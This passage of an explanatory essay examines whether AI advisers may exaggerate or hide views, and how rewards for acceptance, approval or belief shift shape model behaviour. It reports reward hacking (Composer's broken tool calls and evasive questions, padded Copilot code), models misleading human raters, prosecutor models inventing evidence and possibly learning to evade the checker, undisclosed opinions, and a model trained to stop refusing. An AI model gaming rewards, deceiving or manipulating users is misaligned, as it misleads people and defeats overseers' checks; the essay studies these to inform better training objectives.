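People who give advice repeatedly seem to understand this risk. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) ran an experiment in which a leader who knew the likely returns could recommend a joint investment that often benefited the leader more than the followers. To protect their credibility, leaders sometimes passed up recommendations that might have been profitable.

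### Is it manipulation, or a nudge?

The third premise concerns ethics, and philosophers disagree about what makes influence wrong. Robert Noggle describes manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the influencer thinks they should meet. Compensating exaggeration is hard to classify under this account because, in the adviser's view, it makes the judge's belief about the quantity more accurate but the judge's belief about the adviser less accurate.

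Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's decision-making. On this view the exaggeration is much harder to defend, because it has to stay hidden to work. The adviser's good intentions don't change that, although they may make the exaggeration more forgivable. Most people would judge a doctor who overstates a risk to get a patient to stop smoking less harshly than a salesman who does so to sell insurance.

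Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest thinking of their altered confidence scores as a nudge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term, define a nudge as a way of presenting choices that predictably changes behaviour without removing options or much altering incentives. Altered confidence fits that definition, but showing 80% for an answer the AI rates at 60% is a false claim about the AI, while putting fruit at eye level in a canteen involves no claim about the fruit. Thaler and Sunstein also hold that governments should use only nudges they would be willing to defend in public, but a designer who publicly defended inflated confidence would be telling users how to correct for it.

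The argument for calling the exaggeration a nudge is that people may not grasp what a confidence of 0.7 means, and a higher number could help them absorb it. If people who see "70%" think the AI is right less often than that, a higher figure might give them a truer picture. But Vodrahalli and colleagues chose their figures to improve people's final answers, not to correct what people believed about the AI. A rule fitted that way will also inflate the figure for people who understand it and simply prefer their own judgment. The researchers agree that their AI can mislead the user, and say the methods are not currently suitable for practical use.

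### What developers' rules and EU law require

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Two of them bear directly on exaggeration. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the value of honesty and transparency requires a model to be truthful about its knowledge, actions and uncertainty, and the value of human agency requires it to help people understand their situation and make their own choices. A model that reports 193 when its estimate is 100 is not being truthful about what it knows.

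The new Spec also addresses the idea that the model is acting for the user's own good. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that lets a model point out overlooked consequences and help a user reflect, for instance before sending an angry email. But the model should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. The compensation formula comes close to doing that, because the adviser chooses what the judge should conclude and then writes a message to produce that conclusion.

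In an earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI also committed not to let its models be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that these "red line" principles are unchanged.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is stricter about exaggeration. Under it, Claude should not tell even white lies, convey more or less confidence than it has, or create false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. The constitution also includes a test that fits compensation closely. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

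The European Union's AI Act forbids much less. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An assistant that exaggerated a medical risk and led patients into needless surgery could fall under the ban. A forecasting tool that reported 193 and led a shop manager to place a better order probably would not, although it would break both companies' rules.

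### Honest ways to fit advice to a listener

These rules allow an adviser to speak differently to different people. One way to tell honest adaptation from exaggeration is to check whether the change gives the listener a more accurate idea of what the adviser thinks. Another is to check whether the change would still work if the adviser explained it.

Choosing words by how readers understand them is honest and would keep working. Since people assign "possible" a lower probability than language models do, an assistant whose estimate is about 50% can say "an even chance" instead, so that readers understand the estimate. Telling them 80% because they will discount it would mislead them about that estimate.

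Giving reasons also works without concealment, because the judge can examine the reasons and reject bad ones. A well-chosen example can help in the same way if it is typical. A dramatic case of a rare side effect may be true and still lead a patient to greatly overestimate the risk.

The order of advice matters because people remember and use only some of what they are told. Naming the most probable illness first, so that a patient doesn't overlook it, is honest and useful. Putting an inconvenient fact at the end of a long answer, so that the reader misses it, exploits the same weakness to mislead.

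An adviser may also recommend a daily walk instead of a daily run because the person is more likely to keep it up. Calling the walk the best exercise would mislead them. The adviser can make the same recommendation honestly by saying that a run would do more good, but that a walk they keep up is better than a run they abandon.

Silence is the hardest case. Noti and Chen's system stayed silent when it expected the person to do better alone, which spared them unhelpful advice without suggesting anything false. But not mentioning that a house has a small plot, in order to raise a buyer's estimate, is deceptive even if every stated fact is true. In an experiment reported in *Deceptive Communication*, people with a conflict of interest preferred evading the truth to lying, especially when they could tell part of the truth. They did not want others to see them as deceptive. A rule that forbids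 only false statements would still let an assistant mislead people by leaving things out.

An adviser that thinks the judge is discounting its advice too much can also say so. It could report 100, add that people usually move only a third of the way toward such advice, and explain why its record justifies moving further. This directly addresses how much weight the judge gives the advice, and gives the judge a chance to mention the festival.

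### Undisclosed opinions in AI advice

An assistant can mislead people about its view without exaggerating anything. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues studied six language models in *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), using 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt and whether it is acceptable to ask a friend what they pay in rent. They first made each model choose a side and treated that choice as the model's position. In new conversations, they asked the model to argue for a given side, to help a user think through a question someone had asked them, or to advise a user who faced the decision personally. In the last two cases, the user said which way they were leaning.

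Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4 according to which side it supported. When asked simply to argue for a side, all six models argued for either one at almost full strength, with hardly any trace of their own position. When the user wanted help thinking, every model followed the user's side less closely. In that case, 46% of replies criticised the user's view one-sidedly if the user leaned against the model's position, compared with 16% if the user leaned the same way as the model.

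In these conversations, 85% of the replies that criticised the user's view never mentioned that the model had a view of its own. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, while none of the other five models did so in more than 9%. Across all replies, models disclosed a view 15% of the time when users faced the decision personally, compared with 8% when users were passing on someone else's question.

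On public policy, three models mostly built on whatever view the user brought, and Grok 4.6 pushed its own view more strongly than the others. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B both reached no verdict in about 88% of replies, but Muse's neutral replies concealed far more. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions, compared with only 4% for Sonnet.

Pradhan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the three models whose internals they could examine, to detect whether the model's position agreed with the user's. On policy questions, the classifier was right 88% of the time for Ministral 14B, against a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies followed the user almost completely. Altering the activity in the opposite direction reversed the advice in two of the three models. The position was therefore present inside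 the model and could have been disclosed, and in those two models it helped shape the advice.

A model that sometimes criticizes a user's view is a better adviser than one that always agrees, but a user who asks for help thinking may mistake the reply for a neutral survey. The experiment measured only the slant of the replies. No human users read them, so it doesn't show how much they would change anyone's mind. It also used just one English template for each kind of request, and nobody has yet compared the AI judges' ratings with human ratings to check for shared errors.

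### What disclosure would repair

Disclosure would correct the user's false impression but might not reduce the influence. Replies in which models stated their own view pushed at least as hard as those that concealed it. Pradhan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which warning people that an AI system was sycophantic changed their opinion of the system but did not reliably reduce its influence on them.

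A judge who knows the rule can undo the exaggeration but may not bother, which is a problem for the fourth premise of the argument against exaggeration. Some people set their clocks five minutes fast, know it, and still leave the house earlier. An openly exaggerating assistant might work the same way, at least for a while. It would no longer deceive anyone, but it would rely on the judge not subtracting the exaggeration. That seems acceptable if the judge asked for it, as the owner of the clock in effect did, and much less so if a company decided it for them.

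The disclosure would also have to be specific. A notice that an assistant "may overstate its estimates" would not let the judge work out from the 193 that the original estimate was 100. Showing both numbers would, but then the assistant could just as well show only the 100. Disclosing an opinion is more useful, because a user who learns which side a model favours can ask for the strongest case for the other side, which all six of these models could write.

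## What would a model learn if it were rewarded for having its advice taken?

Some developers reward a model when people take its advice, whether or not the advice is right. The two ways of measuring this favour opposite kinds of advice. An acceptance reward is given when the user takes a suggestion, so it favours advice the user already agrees with. A belief-shift reward is based on how far the user's beliefs move, so it favours whatever changes people's minds.

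Suppose a user must choose between A and B and leans toward A. Given the assistant's evidence, B has a 70% chance of being right. The user always follows advice to choose A. They follow advice to choose B 40% of the time and otherwise stay with A.

| Advice | Chance that the user accepts it | Chance that it changes the user's choice | Chance that the final decision is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 100% | 0% | 30% |
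| Choose B | 40% | 40% | 46% |

The last figure is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3. If the assistant starts out recommending each option half the time, users accept 70% of its advice and decide correctly 38% of the time. An acceptance reward is 1 for recommending A and averages 0.4 for recommending B, so training makes the assistant recommend A more and more often. By the end, a developer who watched only the acceptance rate would have seen it rise from 70% to 100%, while users would be deciding correctly only 30% of the time, the same as with no assistant.

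Stronger evidence for B wouldn't change this. If B were right 99% of the time, recommending B would lead to the right decision 40% of the time, and recommending A would do so 1% of the time. The acceptance reward would still be 0.4 for recommending B and 1 for recommending A.

A belief-shift reward favours B, which is the better advice here, but it would favour B just as strongly if B were right only 10% of the time. The user would then be right 90% of the time without help and 58% of the time after advice to choose B.

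These figures assume that users are no more likely to follow correct advice than incorrect advice. Real users can sometimes tell the difference. Yaniv found that participants gave somewhat more weight to advice that pointed toward the truth. The more accurately users judge advice, the better their acceptance works as a measure of its quality.

### Training on accepted code

Programmers are in a good position to judge suggestions because they can read the code and run it. Their tools also record acceptance automatically. As a programmer types, an assistant such as GitHub Copilot shows a suggested continuation in grey, and the programmer either presses a key to accept it or keeps typing.

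GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company then realised that focusing heavily on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures, among other things, how many accepted characters programmers keep in their code.

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) explains why rewarding acceptance favours short suggestions. Suppose an assistant can write a seven-line function and each line has an independent 90% chance of being what the programmer wants. All seven lines will be right only 48% of the time. An assistant rewarded for acceptance should therefore offer the function one line at a time, although this gives the programmer more to check and interrupts them more often.

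To test this, they trained a model to predict acceptance from records of about 169,000 Copilot suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. They then took 164 programming problems with known solutions and cut each solution off at every possible point. Every piece was a correct start to the solution, so the full solution would have been the most useful suggestion.

When the programmer's file already contained at least one line of the solution, the piece with the highest predicted acceptance came from the first fifth of the remaining code in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, it was a single token (a word or part of a word). When the file contained only a description of the problem, the top-scoring pieces were of all lengths, with no tendency toward the full solution. No programmers saw these pieces, and the prediction model had learned only from Copilot's own suggestions, which may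 already have been short. The experiment supports GitHub's account but doesn't show how large the effect is in actual use.

Acceptance leaves out how much time a suggestion saves. Mozannar and colleagues show that, under reasonable assumptions, an assistant should stay silent if the chance of acceptance is below:

(time to check the suggestion + delay) / (time to write the code oneself − time to edit the suggestion)

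For example, if checking a suggestion takes 5 seconds, the delay is 1 second, writing the code takes 40 seconds and editing the suggestion takes 10, the threshold is 6/30, or 20%. For a single word that takes 1 second to check and half a second to type, the threshold is 200%, so the suggestion wastes time even if the programmer is certain to accept it.

Mozannar and colleagues could not put the full formula into practice because their best estimates of checking time were hardly better than guessing the median. So they built a filter that hides suggestions with a low predicted chance of acceptance. On past data, it could have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. They calculate that the acceptance rate would have doubled from 22.5% to 45.6%, though they expect this figure to be too high. Excluding the accepted suggestions that the filter would have hidden gives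 about 38%. That is still a large rise, even though the filter improves no suggestions and hides about a fifth of those that programmers accepted.

The makers of Cursor, a rival programming tool, built the choice to stay silent into the reward itself. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate their method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

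0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore maximizes its reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. Almost all of the improvement came from showing users fewer suggestions they would have rejected, which helps someone trying to concentrate.

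In the choice between A and B, the same reward would be 0.75 for recommending A and 0.15 for recommending B. If the user followed advice for B only 20% of the time, the reward for recommending B would be −0.05, less than for saying nothing, so the assistant would never mention the better option to the users most opposed to it. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes the size of the suggestion into account, which should reduce the preference for fragments. The model would still favor suggesting what the user already intends to do, but this does little harm in code completion, because the tool's purpose is to predict the programmer's next step.

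### How models exploit gaps in the reward

Cursor also uses its users' responses to train Composer, an agent that edits code on request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. They also describe two ways the model earned reward without doing better work.

Composer uses tools to do things like read files and run commands. Its developers originally discarded any training example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. The model could therefore avoid a negative reward by making a broken call on a task it was likely to fail, and training made such calls more common. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

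Part of the reward also depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so the model lost nothing by making no edit. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky changes. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, but this reward gave the model no reason to stop asking. The developers changed the reward after they noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling.

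GitHub had the opposite problem when an early version of its reinforcement learning favoured longer suggestions. The model padded its code with unnecessary comments until the developers penalised them. Developers who correct a reward that makes suggestions too short can easily end up with one that makes them too long.

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes such tricks easier to catch, because people trying to get work done will complain. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which annoy everyone, but much less so for agreement with a user's mistaken view, which pleases the user and doesn't reduce the number of edits.

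Programmers also find out fairly soon whether code works. In one test of Composer, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The edits users keep are better evidence than the edits they first accept. But someone who asks which treatment to choose or whether to leave a job may never learn how the other choice would have turned out.

### Approval and sycophancy

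Chatbots seldom have an accept key, so their developers ask people to rate answers instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these ratings, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot becomes sycophantic, meaning it tells people what they want to hear.

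A 2025 update made ChatGPT too eager to please. OpenAI believes that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to this by weakening the influence of the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Raters can also approve a wrong answer because they can't spot the error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether approval training makes this more common. In a reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, another model wrote code. To compare the models' work before and after training, the researchers gave 35 readers three minutes to judge each answer and 10 programming students ten minutes to judge each program.

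Each reading model was trained with one of two reward models. One predicted people's ratings of general chatbot answers, and the other predicted their judgments of arguments about these passages. The programming model was rewarded if its code passed the two simplest tests, because the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong work that people approved, before training | After training |
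|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes.

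Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model wasn't given the passages at all, so it had no way to check whether an answer was right. The reading model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly. When they repeated the training, the reading model chose the same letter for about 98% of its answers.

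They then reran the version with general chatbot ratings, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. They lacked the computing power to rerun the other reading version, examined the programming task only briefly, and did not repeat the tests with people.

The second version of Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many companies also cut long inputs. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because people with limited time can't check a long article either. However, their paper presented the training as standard practice without mentioning these limits.

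The human results still show that people approve more wrong answers when the arguments for them improve, but the rerun casts doubt on whether approval training normally has this effect. Training on approval made the model more accurate when it had the information to answer correctly. Without that information, it could increase its reward only by arguing better.

Assistants often lack facts they need to give good advice, as when participants in Bean and colleagues' study left out relevant symptoms. A chatbot trained on approval could learn to ask for the missing facts, but it could also learn to answer confidently without them, and a patient who can't judge the answer might rate it more highly than a question.

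Chandna and colleagues also distinguish paid raters, who can follow instructions and check answers, from ordinary users, who rate advice about their own lives. They accept that training on users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) cites Williams and colleagues, who found more deception in models optimised for human feedback, and Hu and colleagues, who found that such behaviour can spread to subjects unrelated to the training.

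### A reward for changing minds

Wei and colleagues studied a belief-shift reward. To tell invented claims from real ones, they used 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One language model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of the evidence, and another played a juror. After each of the prosecutor's three messages, the juror replied and stated its probability of voting to convict.

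In some games the juror was neutral and started at 50%. In others the juror was stubborn and started at 10%. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was simply:

juror's final probability − juror's initial probability

The prosecutors were two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which trained on 1,121 of the trials and were tested on the other 100. A larger model, which also played the juror, checked each game for 42 tactics. Wei and colleagues classed 31 as acceptable, such as logical argument, and 11 as misaligned, such as giving false information, misrepresenting real evidence and pressing the juror to change their belief.

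Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. Before training, the smaller model moved the stubborn juror from 10% to 59%, and the larger model moved the juror to 47%. After 100 rounds of training, both moved the juror to 96%.

The number of invented claims also rose, from about one per game to more than six. One case concerned Francis Smith, who stood trial for killing Thomas Millwood in 1804 after weeks of rumours about a ghost in Hammersmith. The evidence included that a relative had warned Millwood about his white clothing. A prosecutor model told the juror that nobody had reported seeing a ghost on the night of the killing, a claim that was not in the evidence.

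The models had no instructions to invent evidence, and their learned tendency to do so extended beyond trials. Wei and colleagues tested them, without further training, as a seller trying to persuade someone to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a patient. In these roles, both models invented substantially more claims than they had before training, and the larger one invented more than twice as many.

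Training reinforced whichever tactics the model tried and the juror responded to, honest or not. Across 8,800 games with untrained models, false information, misrepresentation and pressure were among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief, after controlling for the strength of the case and the model's instructions. Logical argument was also associated with a larger change.

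Some of the invented claims were probably mistakes that training had made more frequent, rather than lies. Wei and colleagues showed the models some of these claims and asked whether they were true according to the evidence. As training went on, the claims became more blatant, but the models became worse at recognising any given claim as false. They did worse still when asked in the middle of the trial. A test for deliberate deception alone would miss such mistakes.

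### Why the reward pays more for distortion when people discount advice

Prosecutors gave more false information to stubborn jurors than to neutral ones. By the end of training, the smaller prosecutor gave false information in 73% of games against a neutral juror and in nearly all games against a stubborn one.

The reward helps explain the difference. A juror can't become more than 100% certain, so the prosecutor can gain at most 50 points from a neutral juror, who starts at 50%, and 90 from a stubborn one, who starts at 10%. Suppose honest argument would bring the neutral juror to 90% and the stubborn juror to 50%. Invented evidence can then add at most 10 points with the neutral juror and 50 with the stubborn one.

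The compensation formula gives the same result for numerical estimates if the reward is highest when the listener ends on a chosen target. If the listener starts at 60 and the target is 100, the message that earns the highest reward is 127 when the listener moves 60% of the way toward advice, 193 when they move 30% of the way, and 327 when they move 15%. The less weight people give the advice, the further the reward pushes the advice from the adviser's real estimate.

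What the model learns depends on whether the reward has a target or a limit. If the reward simply increases with how far the listener moves, each extra unit of exaggeration adds 0.6 to it with the most receptive of these judges and 0.15 with the most stubborn. This encourages the model to exaggerate to everyone, and the receptive judges are misled most. Exaggeration may keep increasing the reward until it is large, since Schultze and colleagues' participants moved further when advice was further from their own estimates.

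In either case, the model is rewarded for overcoming resistance, even when the person has a good reason to resist. The shop manager who knows about a festival should resist a forecast that leaves it out. A model trained to change such managers' minds would learn to argue hardest with those who have information missing from its forecast.

### Remedies and their cost

Wei and colleagues tried to keep the prosecutors persuasive while removing the misconduct. They first gave the prosecutors definitions of every acceptable and unacceptable tactic. Before any reward training, these definitions reduced the average number of different misaligned tactics per game by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. Having the models first imitate clean arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, brought the reductions to 45% and 16%.

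These improvements faded once the models trained on the belief-shift reward, which the instructions had not changed. In some games, the prosecutor listed the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning and then used them in its message to the juror.

A penalty worked much better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned tactic that the checking model found in a game. After 200 rounds, the average number of such tactics had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. When the models had also started from GPT-5.4-mini's clean arguments, the reductions were 72% and 61%.

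Models trained with the penalty were less persuasive. Without it, training had increased the shift in the juror's belief by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. With it, the increases were 27% and 26%, or 31% and 49% for the models that had started from clean arguments. The best of these small models had a similar balance of persuasion and good conduct to GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. If the extra persuasion came from invented evidence, the juror is no worse off without it.

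The penalty removed more of the pressure tactics than of the false and misleading claims, perhaps partly because of how it is calculated. A tactic still increases the prosecutor's net reward if it raises the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points, which is possible with a juror who starts at 10%. The penalty also counts each kind of tactic only once per game, so a prosecutor who has invented one claim can invent five more without a further penalty. Penalizing every false claim might work better, although Wei and colleagues did not test this.

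Some of the improvement may also be only apparent. The same model imposed the penalties and counted the tactics afterward, so the prosecutors may partly have learned to write messages that it didn't flag. A separate checker, or a sample read by people, would show how much of the reduction is real.

The researchers also trained the prosecutors to recognise invented claims. The models became almost perfect at this when questioned, but they used about as many misaligned tactics as before. The penalty reduced misconduct without making the models much better at spotting false claims. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that can identify false statements will avoid making them.

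### Do people respond as the simulated juror did?

The juror was a language model, so these results show what a belief-shift reward teaches a model that argues with another model. People may respond to different tactics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relevant experiment with people. In it, 76,977 UK adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

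In one part of the study, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For the open models, this increased persuasion of real listeners by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Accuracy fell as persuasion rose even though the test applied less pressure than Wei and colleagues' training, since the reward only selected among replies and did not retrain the chatbot.

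Other ways of making models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The March 2025 version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

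Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive options would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 in the study. Conversations with that combination contained about 22 claims each, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The study averages were 5.6 claims and 16%. A typical participant would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

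The inaccuracies do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a model to use invented information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across the whole study, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. People apparently responded to the amount of information, and models that supplied more of it made more mistakes. The test with invented information was weak, though, because a 2.5-point difference in accuracy is too small to have much effect on persuasion.

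If false claims don't help persuade people, penalising them might reduce persuasiveness less than it did with the simulated juror. But a developer who rewards persuasion without checking accuracy would still get more false claims, because the model earns more reward by making more claims.

One method in the same study, training the open models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, raised their share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points but produced no statistically significant gain in persuasiveness.

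Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found almost the reverse pattern for persuasion. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read either neutral texts or arguments from one of four models on ten political questions. They had first trained a small model on conspiracy websites to stop it from refusing requests. Training it to imitate persuasive arguments then increased the change in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. Finally, they trained it to prefer arguments that had changed people's minds more over ones that had changed them less, but this added only 0.03 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

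Training a model on belief shifts therefore doesn't always make it more persuasive. Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that their model may already have learned most of what it could from the data through imitation, because both stages used the same arguments. They also compared arguments from a fixed collection, whereas Wei and colleagues' prosecutors could try new tactics and keep those that worked. Dalmiere and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study can't show whether the extra training made the arguments less truthful.

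A model can often try to manipulate people and still fail to influence them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. They told it to use manipulative tactics in one condition and not to deceive or invent information in another. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

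In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the instructions asked for one, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. Both versions changed more minds than the cards, but the more manipulative version did no better than the other. However, it did better on some measures in the experiments on investments and food supplements.

Participants were less likely to move toward the model's position after it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to after it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings and sources. These are correlations from many comparisons, and the model may have turned to guilt because a participant was already resisting. If they reflect cause and effect, a reward based on real people's beliefs would discourage appeals to fear and guilt and encourage the other two tactics.

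Akbulut and colleagues prompted their model rather than training it, so they did not test what a model would learn from such a reward. Training on real people's changes of mind is slow and raises ethical problems, so simulated listeners appeal to developers. But Bean and colleagues' simulated patients poorly predicted where real patients would struggle, and simulated listeners could be just as poor at predicting what persuades people. A model trained with a simulated listener that gives in to fear might learn to frighten users who would have listened more readily to a calm explanation.

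## What training objective would reward good decisions instead?

An outcome objective pays a model for the quality of the decision a person makes after reading its message. For each possible message, the expected reward is:

sum over all decisions of P(decision | message) × expected value of that decision

The developer can estimate the probability of each decision with a response model, or observe what people actually decide. The value of a decision depends on the facts, so the advising model gets no reward for agreement or a change of mind in itself.

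For the user who leans toward A, this objective favours whichever option is more likely to be right. An acceptance reward always favours A, and a belief-shift reward always favours B.

### Where the outcome objective falls short

The formula contains no term for whether the message is true. Suppose B has a 70% chance of being right, but the assistant says that B is certain to be right, which raises the chance that the user follows the advice from 40% to 80%. The user's chance of deciding correctly then rises from 46% (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) to 62% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), so the false claim earns a higher reward than the honest recommendation. The objective would therefore teach a model to break the honesty rules that OpenAI and Anthropic set for their own models.

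The response model may also be wrong. If users distrust claims of certainty and follow them only 10% of the time, they will decide correctly 34% of the time rather than the predicted 62%. Training makes such errors more harmful because it searches for messages the response model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

Observing real decisions avoids this problem but only works when someone can check the result, and even a clear result is a noisy signal of whether the advice was good. If B is right 70% of the time, the model will lose reward for good advice in 30% of cases, so the developer needs many cases to tell good advice from bad.

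Researchers have tried several objectives that avoid some of these difficulties.

### Scoring what the listener ends up believing

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, considered training a model directly on the results of users' decisions. They concluded that this would be difficult, because a developer would have to trace what people learned from a text through to a later decision and its consequences. They reward an intermediate step instead. The model writes a paragraph, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward is:

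ln(probability the reader gives to the right answer)

Suppose the model's evidence supports a diagnosis with 70% probability. If its text leaves the reader at 70%, the average reward is 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3, or −0.61. The average falls to −0.93 if the reader is left at 95%, and to −0.69 if the reader is left at 50%. The average reward is highest at 70%, whereas a belief-shift reward would keep rising up to 100%.

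To teach a small model, Llama 2 7B, to express degrees of confidence, Band and colleagues had it write many paragraphs on each topic. Another model summarised the paragraphs, stating more confidence in claims that appeared more often, and Llama learned to imitate the summaries. They then trained Llama by reinforcement learning with the reward above, using a neural network to simulate the reader.

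Band and colleagues then tested the trained model with people. Those who read its text made much better calibrated forecasts than those who read text from a version trained only to be factually correct, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. In tests with simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science questions and to biographies, which the model had not been trained to write.

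These readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so they had no prior opinion to hold on to. If the response model included readers who discount advice, this objective would reward exaggeration that compensates for the discounting. Suppose the model's estimate is 60%, and the reader starts at 50% and moves 30% of the way toward the figure in the text. If the text gives 60%, the reader ends at 53%. If it gives 83%, the reader ends at about 60%, which earns the highest reward.

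Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models on whether a listener accepts an answer, but made acceptance good only when the answer is right. Their objective ranks the four possible results:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one (equally good).
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

The researchers collected ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. They deleted the answer from each response and showed the rest to a simulated listener, which had to judge by how confident the remaining text sounded. They then trained the model to prefer responses that led to better results on this ranking.

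Five people later judged answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the retrained one, while the number of right answers they accepted barely changed (31 and 30). They made the correct choice for about 52% of the original model's answers and 69% of the retrained model's. Training with a listener seems to matter to this result, because in tests with the simulated listener, models trained only to give right answers did much less to help it tell right answers from wrong ones.

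The reward checks only the main short answer in each response, so it does not penalize invented details that accompany a correct answer. The retrained model gave more supporting details than before. It also learned some unpleasant ways to sound sure. In one reply, it gave "Duh" as its reason for being 100% confident that the attack on Pearl Harbor took place in December.

Both experiments used models that are very weak by current standards, so we can't infer much about today's assistants from the exact scores. But the incentives come from the rewards, so they apply to stronger models too.

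### Asking for ratings after the consequences

User ratings are easy to collect, but people usually give them before they know how the advice turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant that can see the features of three products when the customer can't. The assistant might tell a customer who needs 8K resolution that one of the televisions has it. The customer might then buy that television and rate the conversation highly, before finding at home that the claim was false.

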